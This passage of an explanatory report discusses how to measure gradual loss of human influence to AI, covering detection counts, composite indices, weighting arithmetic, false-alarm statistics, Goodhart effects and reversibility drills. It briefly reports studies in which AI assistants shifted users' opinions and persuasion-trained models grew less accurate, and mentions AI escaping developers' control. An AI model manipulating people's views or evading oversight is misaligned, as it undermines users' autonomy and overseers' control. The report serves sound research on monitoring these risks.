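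Neither law will produce a statistic by itself. *The deadline your compliance plan is probably missing*, in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, points out that Article 50 doesn't require suppliers to register in the EU's AI database. Nobody has to report how much marked content they produce, either. Researchers could count marks, but they would miss content that had lost its mark or came from a model that doesn't add one. They could also mistake an increase in marking for an increase in AI content. If the number of marked images doubles in early 2027, the December deadline may account for the whole increase.

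The EU's rule on disclosure has another gap. Publishers must tell readers when AI has written a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This exemption would still apply if the editor's approval had become a formality.

The platform duties look more promising for measurement. Once large platforms check for provenance data, regulators could ask them to publish how many views go to items with an AI mark, items with a camera's signature, and items with neither. Views would measure consumption, and the last group would show how much of it is of unknown origin. Labels also let people act on their preferences. Deezer plans to let users hide AI music from search results by the end of 2026, and 41% of streaming users in its latest survey wanted to filter out such music. If many people use the filter and hear less AI music as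 a result, they will be exercising explicit control.

### Who made it and who shaped it

A count of AI-made content can raise a false alarm because people may direct the AI closely. A campaigner who rejects nine AI drafts of a leaflet and corrects the tenth has probably decided what it says, but a detector would flag it. The count can also miss a loss of influence. If a columnist asks a chatbot which issue matters most this week and what to think about it, then writes every word herself, her column would count as human-made.

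*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) tested something close to the columnist's case. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set to favour one side. Those people's texts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The experiment measures influence itself, because only the assistant's slant differed between the groups. It covered one question and one sitting, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or what happens when people use several assistants with different slants.

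In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. Extra training aimed at persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. So whoever trains a model can affect how strongly it moves opinion. But the participants were taking part in a study, and people at home can close the chat or never raise politics. Persuasion also doesn't by itself show that people are losing influence to AI, because a political party that used such a model would be one group of people influencing another.

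Influence over culture also depends on how varied people's ideas are. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with story ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as better on average, especially those by less creative writers, but the stories were also more alike. As in the adoption game, each writer had a good reason to accept the help, but doing so made the whole collection less varied. It is unclear how far this applies outside the experiment, because all the assisted writers used the same model for the same task. Writers who use different models and tell them about their own lives might produce more varied work.

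AI's influence on spoken vocabulary is easier to track over time. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common in recorded academic talks after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that AI had written or edited, so unscripted conversation is better evidence that people have absorbed the words. Even then, the change may be trivial, because people can pick up words from AI, as they do from television and their children, without changing their beliefs or handing over any decisions.

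If people do learn to write like AI, detectors will produce more false alarms, and the measured share of AI content will rise even if the true share does not. The extra false alarms would be a sign of AI's influence on language, but a detector score could not distinguish them from real growth in AI writing. To check, researchers could have a new sample of people write essays under supervision each year, without AI, and run the essays through the same detector. The share it flagged would give that year's false-alarm rate for the formula. The essays would also show whether people's ideas were becoming more alike even when they wrote without AI.

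## Combining indicators into a warning system

Any indicator can change for reasons unrelated to human influence. The labour share falls when prices rise faster than pay, and an agency's recorded spending on AI drops to almost nothing when a supplier charges it $1. Economists who study wellbeing have a similar difficulty. The chairs of an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, concluded that no single metric can measure a country's health, and recommended a dashboard of indicators shown side by side.

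Combining indicators is most useful when they can mislead for different reasons. A recession can lower both the labour share and junior hiring, but it wouldn't explain why officials miss more of the errors that auditors plant in their files. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. Their hypothesis therefore predicts declines in all three, perhaps some years apart, while many rival explanations predict a decline in only one. If layoffs led voters to demand and win new rules, economic indicators would worsen as political ones improved, which would be evidence against mutual reinforcement.

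### What exists so far

Nobody yet runs a warning system of this kind, but several groups have built or designed parts of one.

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose a composite index, which combines many indicators into one or a few measures. They describe one group's power over another in terms of the first group's resources, how it can use them, which of the other group's actions it can affect, how much it changes the probability of each action, and what both sides give up in the process. For example, a technology company might fund university laboratories and so affect which questions researchers study. The first version covers four groups: academia, civil society, governments and the technology sector. The index is still a design without scores, and Kim and colleagues want experts from all four groups to agree on the indicators through repeated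 rounds of surveys and interviews.

The index would track power among the people and organisations that build, buy, regulate or live with AI, deliberately leaving out the power of the algorithms themselves. It should show any gain in AI companies' power over governments, but it might show nothing if the directors of those companies left their own decisions to AI.

The website *Tracking AI Influence*, which is about gradual disempowerment, gathers metrics of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society and shows them next to recent news. This makes the figures easier to find, but readers still have to decide how large a change counts as a warning.

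In 2026 a team of four researchers released a pilot index of how exposed 27 countries are to democratic backsliding that AI could amplify. It combines 29 AI-specific indicators with 88 general indicators of democratic health, under five headings: economic inequality, the information environment, splits among elites, the state's capacity to regulate, and polarisation. Denmark has the best score, 86.2, and China the worst, 28.6. The index measures conditions that could make a loss of human influence more likely, so a bad score doesn't show that AI has weakened anything yet. Three-quarters of the indicators aren't specific to AI, which may help to explain why the ten best-scoring countries are all liberal democracies. The pilot doesn't cover the use of AI inside the executive branch, though the team plans to work on this.

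Moon and Boudreaux come closest to measuring who decides in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They count "minimal coalitions", groups that can settle a decision but could not if any member left. A five-person lending committee where any three members can approve a loan has ten such coalitions, all human. If the bank replaces three members with AI systems, one of the ten coalitions is entirely AI, the other nine are mixed, and the two remaining people can't approve a loan without an AI system's vote. In the model's end state, a single coalition decides everything.

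If an AI system chooses which five loan applications reach a committee, counting the committee's votes would miss the system's influence. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control and treat it as a separate way to lose influence. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says they are developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

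### How the arithmetic decides the answer

Suppose a country scores 0.55 for people's influence over the economy, 0.90 for the state and 0.20 for culture, where 1 is best. The two usual ways to combine the scores are

$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{0.55+0.90+0.20}{3} = 0.55, \qquad \text{geometric mean} = \sqrt[3]{0.55\times 0.90\times 0.20} \approx 0.46.$$

The arithmetic mean lets a strong domain hide a weak one. If the score for culture halves to 0.10 while the score for the state rises to 1.00, the arithmetic mean stays at 0.55, but the geometric mean falls to 0.38. In the pilot backsliding index, New Zealand ranks 10th of 27 by arithmetic mean but 19th by geometric mean, because it scores relatively badly on polarisation.

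The geometric mean suits the hypothesis that weakness in one domain spreads to the others. It is also more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to errors in low scores. Recording 0.02 for culture instead of 0.20 would lower the geometric mean to 0.21, but the arithmetic mean only to 0.49.

Someone also has to turn each raw figure into a score between 0 and 1. The American labour share of 52.7% scores 0.18 if the scale runs from 50% to 65%, and 0.42 if it runs from 40% to 70%. If the scale runs from the lowest value on record to the highest, every new low changes the scores of earlier years.

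The choice of weights matters as much. The country in the example scores 0.69 if the state gets 60% of the weight and the other two domains get 20% each, but 0.41 if culture gets the 60%. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that the choice of weights can become a political dispute. Equal weights do not avoid the problem. If a dashboard has nine economic indicators and three cultural ones, probably because economic data were easier to find, weighting each indicator equally makes the economy count three times as much as culture.

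Everyone who might set the weights has some stake in the result. AI companies and governments would be judging themselves, and experts may differ from the public about which kinds of influence matter. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, compares composite indices with measures based on people's preferences, which would let the public's priorities count. But if people grew used to AI-made culture and stopped caring who made it, they would give culture less weight, and the index could improve because of the change it was meant to detect.

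One option is to publish no overall score. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) describes a set of measures that uses 155 indicators to cover 174 countries but has no single index of democracy. A 2009 commission on economic statistics compared a single figure for both present wellbeing and sustainability to a car meter that added the car's speed to its remaining fuel. The same objection applies to a figure that combines people's present influence with their chance of regaining it. An article for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives disagrees with the commission, calling the failure to link wellbeing and sustainability the weakest feature of its report.

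*On dashboards and indicators* (International Panel on Social Progress, 2026) argues for deriving a single indicator from a theory, then building the dashboard from it. This is a reasonable objection to dashboards that collect whatever data exist, but there is no agreed theory of human influence to derive the indicator from. A warning system doesn't need an overall score if it has a clear rule for when changes in the separate domains should raise an alarm.

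### False alarms across many indicators

Suppose an agency tracks 20 independent indicators, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year. If human influence has not changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The agency would raise an alarm in most years, and people would soon ignore it.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of indicators. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 4.9%. But the stricter test misses more real changes. A drift that the original test would detect 80% of the time would now trigger an alarm only about 41% of the time, so a slow change in a single series would take even longer to detect.

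A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected fraction of alarms that are false instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. This suits an agency that can investigate a few false leads. The agency could also keep the 5% tests and act only when several indicators raise an alarm together. With 20 independent indicators, the probability of four or more false alarms in the same year is about 1.6%.

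That figure holds only if the indicators are independent, which is unlikely. Inflation can lower the labour share during a slump in hiring. The share of public revenue from taxing work automatically falls with the labour share, so the two together provide little more evidence than one. Much of the data on delegation comes from Anthropic, so a change in how its models classify conversations could shift several measures at once.

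If $n$ indicators have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent indicators. For 20 indicators with a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. Correlation makes it less likely that any false alarm occurs in a given year, but false alarms then tend to come in groups. In the extreme case where all 20 always move together, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 64% to 5%, but every false alarm involves all 20 indicators and looks like overwhelming agreement.

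Whether alarms are independent can greatly change what an observer should believe. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that human influence is falling, then sees alarms in the economy, the state and culture, each twice as likely if influence is falling as if it is not. Three independent alarms are together eight times as likely if influence is falling, so her estimate should rise to 47%. If one common cause set off all three, they count as a single alarm, and her estimate should rise only to 18%. She should therefore look for a recession, a change in method or a shared data source that could explain the agreement before treating it as strong evidence.

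### What happens once the count matters

A measure tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to influence it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose an insurer's AI system settles 1,000 claims a day on its own, and a regulator announces extra inspections for firms where AI makes most decisions. The insurer could have two clerks each click "approve" 500 times a day, which leaves them less than a minute per claim. Its reported number of AI decisions would fall from 1,000 to zero, but the same customers would receive the same payments.

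Government agencies could do the same by classifying an AI system's output as advice. A government could also improve its score on the pilot backsliding index by no longer publishing an embarrassing series, because the index leaves out any indicator for which a country has no data. Similarly, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), pressure to do well on a fixed test of AI systems will eventually undermine the test.

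The best defence is to measure things that are hard to fake. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends testing how many planted errors people catch. The clerks who click "approve" would fail this test, and the insurer could pass it only by giving them time to read the claims, which is what the regulator wanted. A commenter on the post warns that such tests concentrate on errors that are easy to anticipate. They also miss failures of the institution, such as a clerk who spots a mistake but fears liability if she reports it, or a manager who takes six months to act on her report. Auditors could reduce these problems by varying the errors, keeping them secret and recording whether the outcome changed. They would also need to repeat some kinds of error every year, because otherwise a drop in the detection rate might only mean that the test had become harder.

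### A workable design

A warning system needs several indicators in each domain, including some that show whether people can still change outcomes and whether they could take the work back. One possible selection is:

| Domain | Reliance on people | People's ability to change outcomes | Reversibility test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour share; hiring in exposed jobs | Planted errors that loan officers catch | Insurers settle a sample of claims without AI |
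| State | Share of revenue from taxing work | Time an agency takes to carry out a court ruling | Caseworkers decide a sample of benefit claims without AI |
| Culture | Share of viewing and reading time spent on human-made material | How much less AI content people get when they filter it out | Newsrooms produce an edition without AI |

The last column matters most for the claim that a loss could become permanent. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. A drill can test this directly. For example, a benefits agency might give its caseworkers 100 typical claims and a week to decide them without AI. If they finish 90 with 5 mistakes in the first year, and 60 with 9 mistakes in the fourth, the agency has become much harder to run without AI, even if claimants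 noticed no change.

Drills have limits. An agency that knows the date can bring back retired staff for the week, so some drills should be unannounced. One insurer's success may also depend on people it could hire from competitors, who would be unavailable if the whole industry had to go back at the same time. A drill tests whether staff can do the work, but the agency may lack the money or legal authority to let them. Drills also help preserve the skills they measure, which benefits the agencies that take part but makes their results a poor guide to agencies that do not.

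The thresholds and the responses should be public before the data arrive, so that nobody can move them afterwards. For example:

1. If most of a domain's indicators pass their thresholds for two years running, auditors look for an ordinary cause and publish what they find.
2. If this happens in two domains and drill results are also getting worse, the legislature holds hearings within 90 days. Until then, the organisations concerned keep enough trained staff to do the work without AI.

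*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises against "trip wires" that trigger automatic responses. AI has already passed several remarkable thresholds without a dramatic change in policy, and the right response often depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. This argument concerns measures of AI's abilities, but it applies at least as well to human influence, which is harder to measure. The argument is strongest against automatic bans or taxes. A commitment to investigate and to keep trained staff for a few months is less risky, because little is lost if the alarm proves false. The report also supports tying economic policies to observed effects such as lost jobs and lower wages, provided that governments prepare in advance, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining can take years.

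The people who collect the data should not gain or lose from the result. An AI supplier shouldn't be the only judge of its own usage records, and a ministry that promotes AI shouldn't choose which errors to plant in tests. A national statistics or audit office with a fixed budget and a legal right to see company records would be a better choice. It would probably use AI for some of the analysis, so people should check a random sample by hand.

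The designers should also say what would count against the hypothesis. For example, AI use might at least double over ten years while officials catch as many planted errors as before, drill results hold steady, agencies carry out court rulings as quickly, and the labour share recovers after a recession. If all of this happened, people who expected a visible loss of influence in that period should become less confident.

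The better a warning system is at detecting real losses of influence, the more a period without alarms should lower someone's estimate that influence is falling. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that influence is falling at 20%, and the system has a 10% chance of a false alarm over a decade. If the system would detect a real loss 80% of the time, ten years without an alarm should lower the estimate to about 5%. If it would detect one only 30% of the time, the estimate should still be about 16%. The office that runs the system could estimate the detection rate by adding simulated losses to old data and counting how many the system detects.

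### The case against building one

Measurement on this scale is expensive. V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to measure over 600 attributes of democracy, according to Nord and colleagues. Even well-funded measurement might produce few answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes AI's effects on society as diffuse, difficult to study and, in areas such as education and work, hard to forecast.

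A modest system could cost much less, because statistics offices already publish many of the economic series. Drills take staff time, but two days a year is less than 1% of a caseworker's working time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that building forecasting tools that turn out to be unnecessary would cost far less than neglecting tools that turn out to be needed. It also acknowledges that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any precaution. Governments could start with a few agencies and insurers and expand the system only if the results showed something that existing statistics did not.

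Critics can also object that the figures would look more exact than they are. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that their own 0-to-1 score for human agency does not show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. A headline such as "human influence falls from 0.62 to 0.58" would be close to meaningless, because different weights could turn the fall into a rise. Publishing the results separately, with their ranges of error, would help, though journalists may average them anyway. Leaving influence unmeasured is also risky, since things that nobody measures become neglected, according to OECD's *Beyond GDP*.

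Researchers who spend years measuring slow changes also have less time to work on sudden dangers, such as an AI system that escapes its developers' control. Some monitoring could serve both purposes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an international body to watch for both catastrophic actions by AI systems and gradual damage to human oversight, and it treats small, contained incidents as possible early signs of worse ones. But records of AI incidents would not reveal a fall in the labour share or a failed drill. A joint body might also neglect slow changes whenever an incident made the news, so the staff who track slow changes would need a separate budget.

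The most serious objection is that the alarm could come after the loss is irreversible. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a model in which very accurate AI advice gives people less reason to learn for themselves. Their learning also maintains a stock of shared knowledge, which has a tipping point in the model. Indicators of how well people are doing could stay high for some time because each person still benefits from the advice.

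Tracking what maintains a skilled workforce, such as the number of new trainees, would give earlier warning than counting its members. Suppose an industry has 1,000 human underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, and 30 leave each year while 30 trainees join. If firms stop training, 850 underwriters remain after five years, and the decline may look like ordinary turnover. But the number of trainees falls from 30 to zero in the first year. Drills can also reveal a loss of skill before staff numbers change. Nobody knows where the tipping points are, however, so a warning may still come too late. Some protections therefore need to be in place before any indicator moves. One candidate is a minimum requirement for human participation in high-stakes decisions, which Moon and Boudreaux suggest policymakers consider in areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure.
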